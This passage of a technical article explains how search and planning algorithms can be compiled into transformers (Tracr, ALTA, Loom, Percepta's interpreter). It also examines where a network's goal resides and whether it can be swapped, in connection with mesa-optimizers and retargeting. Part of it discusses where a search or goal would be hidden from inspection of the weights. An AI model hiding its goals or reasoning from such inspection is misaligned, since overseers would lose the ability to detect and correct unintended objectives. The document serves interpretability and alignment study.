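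Frydenlund uses the programs to prove that some transformer can solve the task, but notes that this doesn't mean training can produce one. In training, causal models never learned the task with shuffled connections, even though the sixth program proves that a suitable causal model exists.

The layer counts were useful because they prompted a test of networks with more layers. The extra layers helped one type of model, a non-causal transformer trained on several targets for each map. Its share of successful training runs rose from 45% to 100% with three arms, from 18% to 91% with four, and from 9% to 100% with five. There were about 11 runs in each case. The other types of model didn't benefit from the extra layers.

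There seems to be no published RASP or Tracr program that finds shortest routes on maps that branch freely. It is less clear whether anyone has written one for mazes or for games with an opponent. A game planner would alternate between computing a maximum and a minimum as the players take turns. It would not be much harder to write than the planner above, since Tracr's tables can compute a maximum as easily as a minimum.

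### What a fixed number of layers rules out

RASP has no loops, so the code for the six-state planner has to include every sweep separately. Frydenlund's programs also include each step separately, which is legitimate because the length of the arms is fixed in advance. But a planner compiled with five sweeps can't find a route that needs more than six moves.

Tracr's limit is stricter than RASP's. A RASP program can work for inputs of any length, but adding a seventh state to the map requires compiling a new network with Tracr.

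Theoretical results also describe what transformers can compute when the input keeps growing but the number of layers stays fixed. The main one is the title of a 2022 paper by Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith, *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*. In a saturated transformer, each head spreads its attention evenly over the highest-scoring positions and ignores the rest, which is also how RASP's `aggregate` works. A threshold circuit consists of gates that each check whether enough of their inputs are 1. Constant depth means that the number of gate layers stays fixed as the input grows, though the number of gates may increase.

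Deciding whether a route connects two places on an arbitrary map is probably too hard for such circuits. Complexity theorists generally expect this, but nobody has proved it. According to Saparov and colleagues, Sanford and colleagues showed in 2024 that transformers need a logarithmic number of layers to decide whether parts of a graph are connected, which matches the joining layout. Any such result must also assume a limit on width, because a network of unlimited width could check every possible route at once and would need hardly any depth.

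These results suggest that no single RASP program, with its fixed number of layers, will plan correctly on maps of every size. They don't restrict a planner for six states, because a large enough table can hold the answer to every question about a map of fixed size.

Theorists often study C-RASP, a variant of RASP with yes/no variables and whole-number counts. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) summarise how it relates to transformers in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*. A C-RASP program of a given depth can recognise a set of inputs if and only if a transformer of the same depth with fixed numerical precision can. A transformer that implements the program needs at most two dimensions per variable, plus a constant number of extra dimensions.

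C-RASP can add counts and take minimums, which is most of what a planner does. However, it moves information between positions only by counting how many earlier positions have some property, and that property can't depend on the position doing the counting. A position therefore can't read from "the state that action A leads to", the way positions in the planner above do. The programmer can instead give each of the six states its own variable and do all the work at a single position, without attention. This takes about 50 variables for two sweeps, or roughly 100 dimensions. More states require more variables, so again no single program covers every map.

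Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, attribute the difference to the same cause. They define a RASP variant with real softmax attention and show that, with rounded values and some restrictions on the weights, its programs are equivalent to C-RASP as long as they don't use position numbers. They also note that C-RASP is strictly less expressive than FO(M), a logic that can express statements about the majority of positions. Earlier work showed that FO(M) is enough to describe transformers whose numerical precision grows only slowly with input length.

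The remaining limit comes from RASP's yes/no selectors, which, as Lindner and colleagues acknowledge, restrict the algorithms the language can express. This affects a planner whenever it chooses between options. A trained attention head can give better options higher scores and so pick the best of many in one step. A RASP program needs a series of two-way minimums or the counting method above, which makes the compiled search deeper than a transformer needs to be.

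## What changes when the compiled model can loop or run a program step by step?

The planners in the previous section can only search for as many steps as the programmer wrote out before compiling. A transformer can get past this limit by running more than once. In one design, the network sends its residual stream back through the same layers. In another, it outputs a token, adds it to its input and runs again, as a chatbot does when it reasons before answering. Researchers have built weights for both designs, and some of these networks can run a search program, such as a Sudoku solver.

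### How ALTA writes a loop

Peter Shaw and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google designed *ALTA* so that a compiled transformer could loop. While a RASP program lists all its operations in order, an ALTA program describes a single round of one attention layer and one MLP layer, which the compiled transformer repeats with the same weights.

The program consists of variables, attention heads and an MLP function. Each variable holds a value at every position, as RASP's s-ops do, and can be categorical (one of a fixed list of values), numerical, or a set of values. The attention heads move values between positions, and the MLP function updates the variables at each position separately.

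Each head has a query variable, a key variable and a value variable. A position reads from every position whose key equals its query or, if the query is a set, is in that set. ALTA drops RASP's custom tests, such as "smaller than", but it can still express any yes/no selector, because the MLP layer in the previous round can compute the set of positions that each position should read from.

The MLP function differs more from Tracr's. ALTA stores a list of transition rules instead of a lookup table for every combination of values. Each rule gives some conditions on the variables and the new value that follows if they all hold. A variable keeps its old value if no rule applies. The compiled MLP needs one hidden unit per rule, so its size depends on how many cases matter rather than how many are possible. For example, a full table that checks whether five letters form a word would have 26⁵ entries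 (about 11.9 million), while 1,000 rules are enough for a vocabulary of 1,000 words.

Shaw and colleagues' main example computes the parity of a row of 0s and 1s, or whether it contains an odd number of 1s. Each position starts with `parity` equal to its own input. A second variable, `done`, starts at 1 in the first position and at 0 elsewhere. Two heads fetch the left neighbour's `parity` and `done`. If a position isn't done and its left neighbour is, the MLP combines the two parities (the result is 1 if exactly one of them is 1) and sets `done` to 1.

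| Input 1, 0, 1 | First position | Second position | Third position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, done | 0 | 1 |
| After round 1 | 1, done | 1, done | 1 |
| After round 2 | 1, done | 1, done | 0, done |

The last position ends with 0 because the row has two 1s. Without the `done` variable, the third position would combine its value with the second position's unfinished value in the first round. The function is short when written as rules because `parity` changes in only two of the 16 combinations of the four yes/no values, and `done` needs one more rule.

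`done` also determines when the network stops. An ALTA program can name a halting variable and the value that marks a position as finished, and the compiler then produces a Universal Transformer, whose number of rounds depends on the input. The parity program takes N − 1 rounds for a row of N symbols. The programmer can instead set a maximum number of rounds.

ALTA shares some of Tracr's restrictions. Its networks have no layer norm, and the compiler must be given the possible inputs, as well as the number of positions if the program numbers them. ALTA also has limited support for arithmetic on real numbers.

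### The six-state planner as a loop

The planner from the previous section repeats one update, so it fits this format well. The version below reads the map from the input, which gives each state's two neighbours as one number (6 times the state that A leads to, plus the state that B leads to). In the distances, 6 stands for infinity. Like the Tracr version, this is an invented example that nobody has compiled, and its sizes come from applying ALTA's rules by hand.

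```
vars = {
  "idx":    var(range=6, position_init_fn=lambda i: i),
  "to_A":   var(range=6, input_init_fn=lambda x: x // 6),
  "to_B":   var(range=6, input_init_fn=lambda x: x % 6),
  "dist":   var(range=7, position_init_fn=lambda i: 0 if i == 5 else 6),
  "action": var(range=2),    # 0 means A, 1 means B
}
attention_heads = {
  "dist_A": qkv("to_A", "idx", "dist"),
  "dist_B": qkv("to_B", "idx", "dist"),
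}
def ffn_fn(z):
  nearest = min(z["dist_A"], z["dist_B"])
  if nearest + 1 < z["dist"]:
    z["dist"] = nearest + 1
    z["action"] = 0 if z["dist_A"] <= z["dist_B"] else 1
```

In each round, every state fetches the distances of its two neighbours. If the route through one of them is shorter, the state updates its distance and records the action that leads to that neighbour. On the example map, two rounds give the same distances and actions as before, with B from state 0 and A everywhere else.

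The three distances can combine in 343 ways, but very few can occur when something has to change. The search spreads outwards from the goal one move per round, so a state's distance changes only once, from infinity to its final value. Ten rules make this change. Five apply when the neighbour reached by A has a distance from 0 to 4, and five apply when only the neighbour reached by B does. Another five rules switch the action to B in the second case. The network also needs rules that clear the heads' results between rounds.

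| Planner with the map in the input | Compiled with Tracr | ALTA loop |
|---|---|---|
| Layers with their own weights | 24 | 2 |
| Layers that run in sequence | 24 | 10 |
| Attention heads | 12 | 2 |
| Residual dimensions | 148 | 41 |
| Residual dimensions with 64 states | about 8,600 | 389 |

Looping accounts for the saving in weights and most of the saving in width, since every round reuses the same dimensions. It doesn't shorten the search. The number of layers in sequence falls from 24 to 10 because a single ALTA rule can use all three distances, so one MLP layer replaces both minimum operations.

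The loop removes the limit on route length because running more rounds takes no new weights, although the programmer still has to list the possible distances. A smaller version could store only whether a state has a route yet, instead of its distance, because the action is already stored. A seventh state would still require a new network, since the variables need room for its number. Halting is also more complicated than in the parity program. A state could count as finished once it has a finite distance, but on some maps a state has no route to the goal and would never finish, so setting a maximum number of rounds is safer.

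In the Tracr planner, the distances from every sweep are still in the residual stream at the end, each in its own dimensions. The loop reuses the same dimensions, so each round overwrites the last, and seeing the search progress requires recording the stream after every round. However, `dist` stays in the same place throughout, and the goal appears only in its starting value.

### Running one instruction at a time

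The ALTA planner repeats one particular algorithm. A more general approach is to build a transformer that works like a computer's processor. Each pass through its layers carries out one instruction of a program, and the program is part of the transformer's input.

In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023), Giannou and colleagues built a looped transformer that runs programs step by step. It has ten layers with hand-designed weights and executes a single instruction, SUBLEQ, short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". SUBLEQ takes three addresses, a, b and c. It subtracts the number at a from the number at b and stores the result at b. If the result is zero or negative, the program jumps to the instruction at c. Otherwise it goes on to the next instruction. SUBLEQ alone is enough to write any program, though usually a long one.

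*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) implements 22 kinds of instruction in eight layers. Its state is a table of numbers with one column per token position. The smaller configuration has 146 rows and 512 columns. The first 32 columns are a scratchpad, the next 160 hold the program's data and the remaining 320 hold its instructions. The network stores each value in binary, with −1 for 0 and +1 for 1. A program counter in the scratchpad gives the address of the next instruction.

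Suppose the next instruction is a SUBLEQ, address a holds 5 and address b holds 3.

| Layer | What it does in this example |
|---|---|
| 1 | An attention head finds the column whose address matches the program counter and copies the instruction from it |
| 2 | Three heads fetch the contents of the three addresses, and the MLP sets up 3 and 5 for subtraction |
| 3 | The MLP rounds both numbers to exact −1s and +1s; other instructions use this layer to follow pointers |
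| 4 | The MLP computes 3 − 5 = −2 |
| 5 | A head writes −2 to address b |
| 6 | The MLP notes that the result is not positive, and also adds 1 to the program counter in case there is no jump |
| 7 | The MLP chooses c as the next address |
| 8 | The MLP rounds the memory and the program counter again, so that small errors don't build up |

The next pass starts with the instruction at c. Checking whether 3 is at most 5 took all eight layers, and a search program makes such comparisons constantly.

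Layer 4 uses an MLP to do exact arithmetic. To find the bit of x − y that is worth P (1, 2, 4 and so on), the layer keeps only the bits of x and y worth less than 2P and subtracts, which gives a difference D. The bit is 1 if D is at least P or lies between −P and −1. Otherwise it is 0. For 3 − 5, the bit worth 1 has D = 1 − 1 = 0, so it is 0. The bit worth 2 has D = 3 − 1 = 2, so it is 1. All the higher bits have D = 3 − 5 = −2, so they are 1, and the result is 11111110, the 8-bit binary form of −2. Each threshold takes two hidden units, because ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t) is 1 for any whole number t ≥ 0 and 0 for any negative one. Turkcan checked the result for all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers.

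The other instructions use the same subtraction layer. For addition, layer 2 first flips the sign of one number. For copying, the number subtracted is 0. This reuse lets Loom support 22 instructions with fewer layers than Giannou and colleagues needed for one.

Turkcan also wrote a compiler from a subset of C to Loom's instructions. One demonstration, a solver for 9×9 Sudoku puzzles, compiles to 284 instructions. An earlier version took 1,085, mostly because Loom had no instruction for writing to an address that the program had just calculated, so the compiler had to produce a branch for every cell of the grid wherever the code filled in a digit.

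Turkcan describes the solver's method as "iterative backtracking". Such a solver puts a digit in an empty cell, moves to the next one, and returns to change an earlier digit when nothing fits. It is "iterative" because it uses a loop, whereas textbook versions often use a function that calls itself. The solver is a search in the narrow sense because it generates candidates and keeps or rejects them by a criterion, though that criterion is a set of rules to satisfy and not a score to maximise. Turkcan ran 111 tests on Loom's instructions and on small compiled programs, and all of them succeeded, but does not report how many puzzles the solver finished or how many passes it took.

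Loom stores the Sudoku solver and its rules in the state, in the columns reserved for instructions, so none of this search is in the weights. The same weights, 99.9% of which are zero, also run a sorting program and a game of Snake. Someone who examined only the weights would find a small processor. Whether the network counts as an optimizer therefore depends on whether the program is part of the network or part of its input, and the usual definition of a mesa-optimizer doesn't settle this.

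Loom's generality also makes it slow. It carries out one instruction per pass, while the ALTA planner updates all six states at once. Even if updating a state took only ten Loom instructions, two sweeps would take 120 passes, or 960 layers in sequence. A pass takes about 10 milliseconds on a good consumer graphics card, so a search with a million instructions would take almost three hours.

*Simulation of Graph Algorithms with Looped Transformers* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2024) extends Giannou and colleagues' design towards route finding. According to Turkcan's summary, the paper adds a second memory to the SUBLEQ machine to run algorithms on graphs, which are maps of places and connections like the six-state map. A few later projects, including *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) and *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026), write compiled circuits into pretrained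 language models.

### An interpreter that writes out its steps

*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026), a blog post published by the AI company Percepta on 11 March, describes a transformer that acts as an interpreter for WebAssembly, running programs by writing tokens. WebAssembly is a low-level instruction set into which programmers can compile C code. The network has seven layers, a residual stream of only 36 dimensions, and 18 two-dimensional attention heads.

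The network reads the program as part of its input text. A program that adds 3 and 5 has four instructions: push 3, push 5, add, and output. The network then writes a record of the run, showing that 3 and then 5 went onto the stack (the pile of numbers that WebAssembly instructions work on), the addition replaced them with 8, and the program output 8 and halted. Each instruction takes at most five tokens. The network never changes what it has written, so to find a variable's current value, it has to look back to the last place where it wrote that variable.

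An attention head with two dimensions can do this lookup. Suppose the network has stored values under the numbers j = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and wants the one stored under i. Each stored entry has the key (2j, −j²), and the query is (i, 1). Multiplying them gives

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²,

which is largest when j = i. (At least one copy of the post prints the key without the minus sign, but the formula works only with it.) With i = 3, the entries for j = 2, 3 and 4 score 8, 9 and 8, so the head reads the entry for j = 3.

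Two-dimensional keys also make the network fast. An ordinary transformer compares each new token's query with every earlier key, so each step takes longer as the record grows. Two-dimensional keys are points on a plane, and the best match for a query is the point furthest in the query's direction. That point is always on the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would form around all the points. By keeping track of the hull, the program that runs the network can find the best match in time that grows only logarithmically with the record's length. For a record of a million tokens, that means around 20 comparisons instead of a million.

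Percepta's Sudoku demonstration took a solver compiled from ordinary code and ran it inside the interpreter. Tzamos reports that it solved a famously hard puzzle by Arto Inkala in under three minutes and reached 100% accuracy on the Sudoku benchmarks that trained networks fail. At the reported speed of more than 30,000 tokens per second, three minutes is enough for about 5.4 million tokens. The post doesn't give the solver's algorithm, but a record of that length would be consistent with a lot of trial and error.

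According to a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev, another demonstration ran the Hungarian algorithm, also at over 30,000 tokens per second. Given a table of what each pairing would cost, this algorithm finds the cheapest way to match two groups, such as workers and jobs. It is closer than Sudoku to an optimizer with an objective, since it looks for the lowest total cost and not just any valid answer.

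### Compiled or trained?

Tzamos's post is unclear about whether the weights were trained or compiled. Tzamos writes that "the model learns an interpreter", which suggests training, but the next sentence refers to "the compilation machinery we built for generating those weights".

Other evidence points to compilation. PyPI's *MLX Python port of Percepta's transformer-vm*, an outside programmer's partial translation of Percepta's code, lists "analytical weight construction" and a scheduler among the parts that still need translating. Neither belongs to an ordinary training setup. Percepta's later post, *Constructing an LLM-Computer*, is about turning traditional programs into weights, according to PulseAugur's *Percepta Research builds LLM-Computer by converting programs to transformer weights*. It is therefore very likely that Percepta calculated the weights and that "learns" was a loose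 choice of word.

The later post may go further than the interpreter. In the March post, Tzamos wrote that the same machinery could in principle compile a program directly into the weights, so the network would no longer need to read it as tokens. A Sudoku solver compiled that way would be much closer to a compiled optimizer than an interpreter running a solver is, because the search would be in the weights.

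Others have built similar networks. Hugging Face's *WASM Interpreter Transformer* is another WebAssembly interpreter, and according to its description, a compiler set every weight without training data. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, a post on austegard.com, set out to check Percepta's claims, and GitHub's *llm as computer* describes an executor for 55 instructions that uses the same kind of lookup. These projects support the claim that the method works, but they are weaker evidence about speed because the developers reported their own figures. The GitHub page gives 67 to 126 million steps per second for one version of its executor and 2 to 3 million for another, so such figures reflect the surrounding software as much as the transformer.

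### Search over a written record

Theorists have also studied what a transformer can do when it can write down intermediate steps (chain of thought). Two results from 2026 are directly relevant to search.

*Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies search through a tree that the network can't see. At each step, the network uses the written record of the search so far to choose one state from all those it knows about but hasn't visited. The environment then reveals that state's children and a noisy estimate of how good the state is.

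One simple strategy picks an unvisited state whose parent has the highest estimate. Suppose the starting state has an estimate of 0.2 and two children, and the network has visited the first child, which has an estimate of 0.6 and two children. Of the three unvisited states, the strategy picks one of the two whose parent scored 0.6. Other strategies choose at random, or weigh good estimates against how rarely the search has visited a branch, as game-playing programs often do.

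Kim and colleagues give explicit constructions of transformers whose probabilities for the next state exactly match those of each strategy. The number of layers stays the same however long the search runs, but the width must grow in proportion to the number of steps and to the number of children per state, because the network must be wide enough to tell all the states apart. A search of 50 steps with two children per state can involve up to 101 states.

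These weights could not be loaded into a standard model, because the proofs assume attention that picks out the best match exactly, no layer norm, and MLP layers that can compute any function of a single position. The environment generates and scores the candidates, and the transformer only decides where to look next. A network built this way would therefore be an unusual optimizer, with a search strategy but no criterion of its own for judging candidates. Trained models in the same paper were much less capable. The language model Qwen3-8B did about as well as choosing at random, but it improved after Kim and colleagues trained it on records of searches.

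*Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) deals with algorithms in general. Earlier proofs had shown that transformers with chain of thought can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that has to move along a tape to reach stored data. Such transformers can therefore run any algorithm, but the imitation is slow. Li and colleagues instead have the transformer imitate a Word RAM, an idealised computer that can reach any memory cell in one step, as textbook algorithms assume.

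Their transformer writes every memory change into the transcript as an address followed by a value, both in binary. In the six-state planner, lowering state 0's distance to 2 would add an entry with the address 000 and the value 010. The network later reads that distance in two attention steps. The first finds the most recent entry with the address 000, and the second fetches the value next to it. For each instruction, the network looks up which line of the program comes next, fetches the numbers that line needs, calculates the result and writes it to the transcript.

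Writing a number takes one token per bit, so an algorithm that takes t steps needs on the order of t × w tokens, where w is the number of bits in a memory address. If the algorithm multiplies, it needs on the order of t × w². Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard route finder that always extends the shortest route found so far, takes roughly 500 steps on a map of 64 states with two actions each. With w at about 10, it needs about 5,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors. Going through a Turing machine could take 500², or 250,000 tokens.

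However, the network's width grows slowly with the size of the problem, so a large enough map needs a new network. Li and colleagues avoid this growth in two other designs. One adds a recurrent layer, which carries a running summary from token to token. The other uses continuous chain of thought, in which the network passes its output vector to the next step without turning it into a word.

*Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) includes code for a related construction, with one compiler that turns Word RAM programs into a restricted type of transformer and another that turns transformers of that type back into Word RAM programs. Compiling a program into a transformer and back preserves its output, but the resulting program can take far more steps than the original. The second compiler is therefore not an easy way to recover a tidy search program from a network.

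### Where an observer can see the search

The six-state planner could run in any of these ways, and what an observer could see of it would differ.

| Where the search takes place | Examples | What grows in a longer search | Where the intermediate results are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one forward pass | Tracr planner | Layers or width | In the residual stream, with a separate place for each step |
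| Across loop iterations | ALTA planner, Loom | Number of passes | In the residual stream, where later passes overwrite them |
| Across output tokens | Percepta's interpreter, Li and colleagues' construction | Length of the transcript | In the transcript |

If the model searches in a single pass or a loop, it outputs only the final answer. An observer would see the planner choose B from state 0 but would have to look inside the network to find the distances, 2 and 1, that led to the choice. These are the cases where a tool for detecting learned optimizers is useful.

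In Percepta's interpreter, the distances would appear as numbers in the transcript, which has to be complete because the network has no other memory of the run. A complete transcript can still be hard to read. The Sudoku run may have produced millions of tokens of stack operations, and recognising backtracking in them would be like recognising it in a log of machine code. However, an observer could do it with ordinary software and without access to the weights.

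Continuous chain of thought falls between these cases. The search proceeds one output step at a time, as in a written transcript, but each step is a vector instead of text. An observer would have a record of every step but still need interpretability tools to read it.

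## Can the goal be kept separate and swapped?

The six-state planner's goal appears in one line of its code, `d0 = 0 if indices == 5 else inf`, which sets the starting distances. Replacing the 5 with a 2 should send the planner to state 2 without changing anything else. Whether the same swap works in the compiled network depends on where the compiler put the goal. That location also affects whether the network has a goal of its own or only follows an instruction.

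### Moving the goal from state 5 to state 2

The calculation below uses the planner with a fixed map and four sweeps, which are enough for any goal on this map. With the new line, state 2 starts at a distance of 0 and the other states at infinity. In the first sweep, states 1 and 4 get a distance of 1, because action A leads from state 1 to state 2 and action B from state 4 to state 2. States 0 and 3 get 2 in the second sweep. State 5 gets 3 in the third, because its only way out is action B, which leads to state 0.

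For states 0 to 5, the distances to the goal change from 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 to 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 3. From state 0, A leads to state 1, which is one move from the new goal, and B leads to state 3, which is two moves away, so the action at state 0 changes from B to A. The action also changes at every other state except state 1.

Changing the goal from 5 to 2 changes four entries of one weight matrix, two from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0. The matrix is in the MLP layer that computes `d0`, which connects each of the six position dimensions to one of two outputs, "distance 0" or "infinity". Only the goal position connects to "distance 0", so the change connects position 2 to that output and position 5 to "infinity".

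Every weight in the other 19 layers stays the same. These layers include the ten attention heads, which encode the map, and all the tables that compute minimums. The residual stream also keeps its layout, because the possible values of `d0` are 0 and infinity whichever state is the goal. These counts, like the planner's sizes, come from applying Tracr's rules by hand.

### Checking a swap

To test a goal variable, a researcher changes its value, works out from the map which action the planner should now choose in each state, and then runs the network to compare its actions with these predictions. The planner has 36 such predictions, one for each combination of goal and state.

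| Goal | Distances from states 0 to 5 | Actions at states 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 | A, B, A, A, A, B |
| 1 | 1, 0, 1, 3, 2, 2 | A, A, B, A, B, B |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 3 | A, A, B, B, B, B |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 0, 3, 2 | B, B, A, A, A, B |
| 4 | 2, 3, 4, 1, 0, 3 | B, B, A, B, A, B |
| 5 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 | B, A, A, A, A, A |

In five of the 36 cases, both actions are equally good and the planner's tie-breaking rule picks A. The planner has no action for staying put, so its action at the goal means little.

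A network that kept acting on goal 5 after the swap would still match 13 of the 30 predictions for the other goals. It would match only one of the six for goal 2, so goal 2 is the most informative single swap.

Checking actions alone can miss a fault. The two-sweep planner gets all 36 actions right, but for four of the goals it leaves at least one distance that should be finite at infinity. Since Tracr keeps each sweep's distances in their own dimensions, a researcher can compare these distances with the table too.

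The swaps so far edited weights. An activation swap instead replaces a value inside one run with the corresponding value from another run. The fixed-goal planner computes the same `d0` on every run, so swapping it would change nothing. Adding a seventh input token that names the goal would fix this. Every position can copy the goal in the first attention layer, which is otherwise idle, and the next MLP layer can set `d0` from it.

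Even then, a network could pass without searching, because a table of 36 stored answers, indexed by goal and state, would respond correctly to every goal swap on the fixed map. The test therefore has to vary the map as well, using the version of the planner that reads its map from the input.

Suppose one run uses the original map with goal 5, and state 0 outputs B. A second run uses goal 2 and a slightly different map, on which A leads from state 1 to state 5 instead of state 2. The distances to the goal in the second run are 3, 4, 0, 2, 1, 4, and state 0 outputs B again. Copying `d0` from the second run into the first should make the network plan for goal 2 on the original map, so state 0 should output A, although it output B in both runs.

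Copying the final distances instead would give B, because those distances still reflect the second map. Many values inside a planner depend on the goal, and swapping any of them can change the output, but only swapping the goal variable should produce the right plan on a map that was not used in the other run.

### Four places to put a goal

| Where the goal is | What changes when the goal moves from 5 to 2 | Does the network have an inner objective? |
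|---|---|---|
| A lookup table in the weights | Four weights | Yes |
| A token in the input | One token | Only "reach the state that the token names" |
| A constant in a program held in memory | A few numbers in memory, or one in the program's text | Disputed |
| Spread through later tables | Many weights, and someone must first work out the new values | Not if only the finished plan is left |

Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires the system to explicitly represent its objective. The planner with a lookup table meets this requirement. Its goal is in a known place, the rest of the network uses that goal to choose between routes, and nothing in the input can change it.

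When the goal is in the input, the same search follows an instruction, but the rule for finding that instruction is still fixed in the weights. A trained network might learn to read its goal from the last token when its developers meant a token with a particular label. Both rules would pick the same token until someone changed the order of the input, as with the red doors in the maze example.

Storing the planner as a program in memory separates the goal further from the weights, because the goal can be swapped without changing any weights. In Loom, the eight-layer processor that Turkcan designed, a planner could keep its goal in one memory cell as an 8-bit number. Changing the goal from 5 (00000101) to 2 (00000010) would flip the sign of three numbers in the state table. In Percepta's interpreter, it would change one number in the program that the network reads as text.

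A network can also perform well with no goal represented anywhere. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) examines a small network that plays the video game Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra wrote the network's 20,486 weights directly, without training, and only 815 are non-zero. Two units in the first layer track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column.

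The network averages 502.9 points per game, but it has no connection to the bricks, so if the game awarded points only for bricks on the left, no weight would correspond to that change. The landing column is a target of sorts, but the network steers towards it as a thermostat steers towards a temperature, without comparing plans. Two language models separately translated the weights into Python programs that matched the network in all 49,189 game states tested, so the people who examined the network probably did not overlook a connection to the bricks.

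Astra did the search for a good strategy before writing the network's weights. The network scored 0.5 on a version of the game with left and right swapped and 0.0 on an upside-down version. When given the changed rules, Astra wrote new networks that averaged 515 on both versions.

### How a compiler can blur the goal

If the map and goal were both fixed, a compiler that precomputed everything it could would run the whole search during compilation and keep only the six-entry table from state to action. Changing the goal to 2 would alter five of the six rows, and whoever edited them would already need to know the new plan, so the search would have to happen outside the table.

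Tracr does less in advance. As Lindner and colleagues describe it, the compiler does not determine the value a variable takes at each position, so the sweeping planner keeps its separate `d0`.

The layout that scores all plans at once does lose its separate goal, because Tracr merges the goal check with the step before it. From state 0, the merged table marks plan BA as successful when the goal is 5 and plan AA when the goal is 2. Changing the goal from 5 to 2 moves the mark from BA to AA, and no entry in the table refers to either goal state.

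Partial blurring may be the more awkward case for a test. Suppose the map comes from the input, and the compiler saves four layers by merging the first sweep into the starting distances. State 5 then starts at 0, and any other state starts at 1 if its token shows that an action leads to state 5. The goal is now stored in both a table of positions and a table of tokens. Moving it correctly to state 2 means changing the entries for two positions and for 18 of the 36 possible tokens.

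If a researcher finds and edits only the table of positions, states 3 and 5 still start with a distance of 1, left over from the old goal. At state 3, both actions now look equally good, and the tie rule picks A, which leads to state 5, the old goal. At state 5, A leads back to state 5, so the planner stays there.

Some compilers deliberately fuse the parts of a program together. *Sutra* (Leonhart, 2026) presents a language that compiles to a PyTorch neural network. Its compiler folds constants from the source code into the weights and reduces the whole program to one graph of matrix operations, with no named variables or function calls. A goal written as a constant would therefore have no label in the compiled network.

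The fusion can be reversible, however. In one of Leonhart's experiments, training changed a single numerical constant in a compiled classifier, and the system wrote the new value back into the source code. Recompiling that code reproduced the trained network's outputs to within about 2 × 10⁻⁷. A compiler that records where it places each constant could locate a goal in the same way, though changing one scaling factor is much simpler than changing the target of a search.

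The surest way to prevent the compiler from precomputing a plan is to supply both the map and the goal in the input, so that neither is available at compile time.

### Is an interpreter that runs a search an optimizer?

An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so the dispute is about what to count as part of the network. When Loom runs its Sudoku solver, the candidate digits are in the network's own state, and its layers do all the comparing and rejecting. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by what happens inside a system, and here the search happens inside the network. Tzamos likewise stresses that Percepta's model executes every step itself, without an outside tool.

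Partial evaluation gives this side another argument. In 1971 the computer scientist Yoshihiko Futamura showed that specialising an interpreter to one program produces a compiled version of that program. Specialising Loom to the six-state planner would in principle move the search and its goal into the weights without changing any output. It would be odd if that change alone made the network an optimizer.

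One argument against calling Loom an optimizer is that it has no search and no goal without a program. If running a search program makes Loom an optimizer, then a laptop is also an optimizer while it plans a route, but not while it plays a film. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* describes the earlier SUBLEQ machine as a frozen transformer "instructed by its input", which is how people usually talk about computers. Hubinger and colleagues were also worried about goals that arise in training without anyone choosing them, whereas the author of a Loom program chooses its goal.

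Both descriptions are accurate, one of the weights alone and the other of the weights with a program loaded. For finding unintended goals, it seems more useful to ask where the program came from. If a person supplied it, the goal is that person's instruction, but if the network wrote it, the goal came from the network, even though it appears only in memory.

That second case has become plausible. According to *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights*, two projects, QwenPU and Qwenputer, have compiled a processor into Qwen3.5-4B, a trained language model. If such a model wrote the planner's code and chose state 2 as the goal, a tool that examined only the processor's weights would find neither the search nor the goal.

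### Retargeting the search

Some researchers hope to swap the goal of a trained AI in the same way as the planner's. The forum post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) calls this "Just Retarget the Search". With good enough interpretability tools, developers would find the AI's internal search process and its internal concept for whatever they want it to pursue, then rewire the search to aim at that concept.

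The plan assumes that trained networks develop a general search that can take different goals, and that their internal concepts match ones humans care about. Wentworth argues that if it worked, it would eliminate the inner alignment problem, the risk that a network's own goal differs from the one its developers trained it for. Developers would still have to choose a good goal.

A compiled planner can demonstrate the rewiring and give researchers a known search process to practise finding. The remaining step, finding the concept, is trivial in a compiled planner because Tracr gives state 2 its own labelled dimension. *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, a later reply, suggests this step will be harder in real systems because the concepts people care about might exist inside an AI but be very fuzzy.

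Replying in the comments, the researcher Rohin Shah doubted that the AI systems that matter would contain a retargetable search. An AI can't examine 10¹⁰⁰ plans, so it may compare ten or a million, and most of the work is then choosing which plans to consider. The route-finding algorithm A*, for example, decides where to look next using a heuristic that estimates the remaining distance. Shah pointed out that retargeting an A* search requires changing the heuristic as well as the goal.

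The planner with the merged first sweep is a small example of this. Its leftover distances of 1 were a useful shortcut for goal 5 but caused errors when the goal moved. Another commenter made the same point about the chess program Stockfish. If someone wanted Stockfish to keep as many pawns as possible instead of winning, its stored endgame positions would be useless.

Wentworth replied that an AI can generate heuristics as needed, and that many of them depend on the environment, not the goal. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which is a helpful estimate for any destination. The planner's number of sweeps similarly depends on the map, not the goal, since the shortest route to any goal on the example map takes at most four moves.

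Shah and Wentworth disagreed partly because they had different systems in mind. Shah pictured an AI that is one big search with one goal, like the planner with its goal in the weights. Wentworth pictured an AI that calls a search repeatedly to solve smaller problems, like the planner that receives its goal as a token. In that design, changing the token redirects only one call, so Wentworth would retarget the outermost call and let the AI set its own subgoals. Shah accepted that this design was plausible but still expected real systems to rely mostly on habits tuned to their training.

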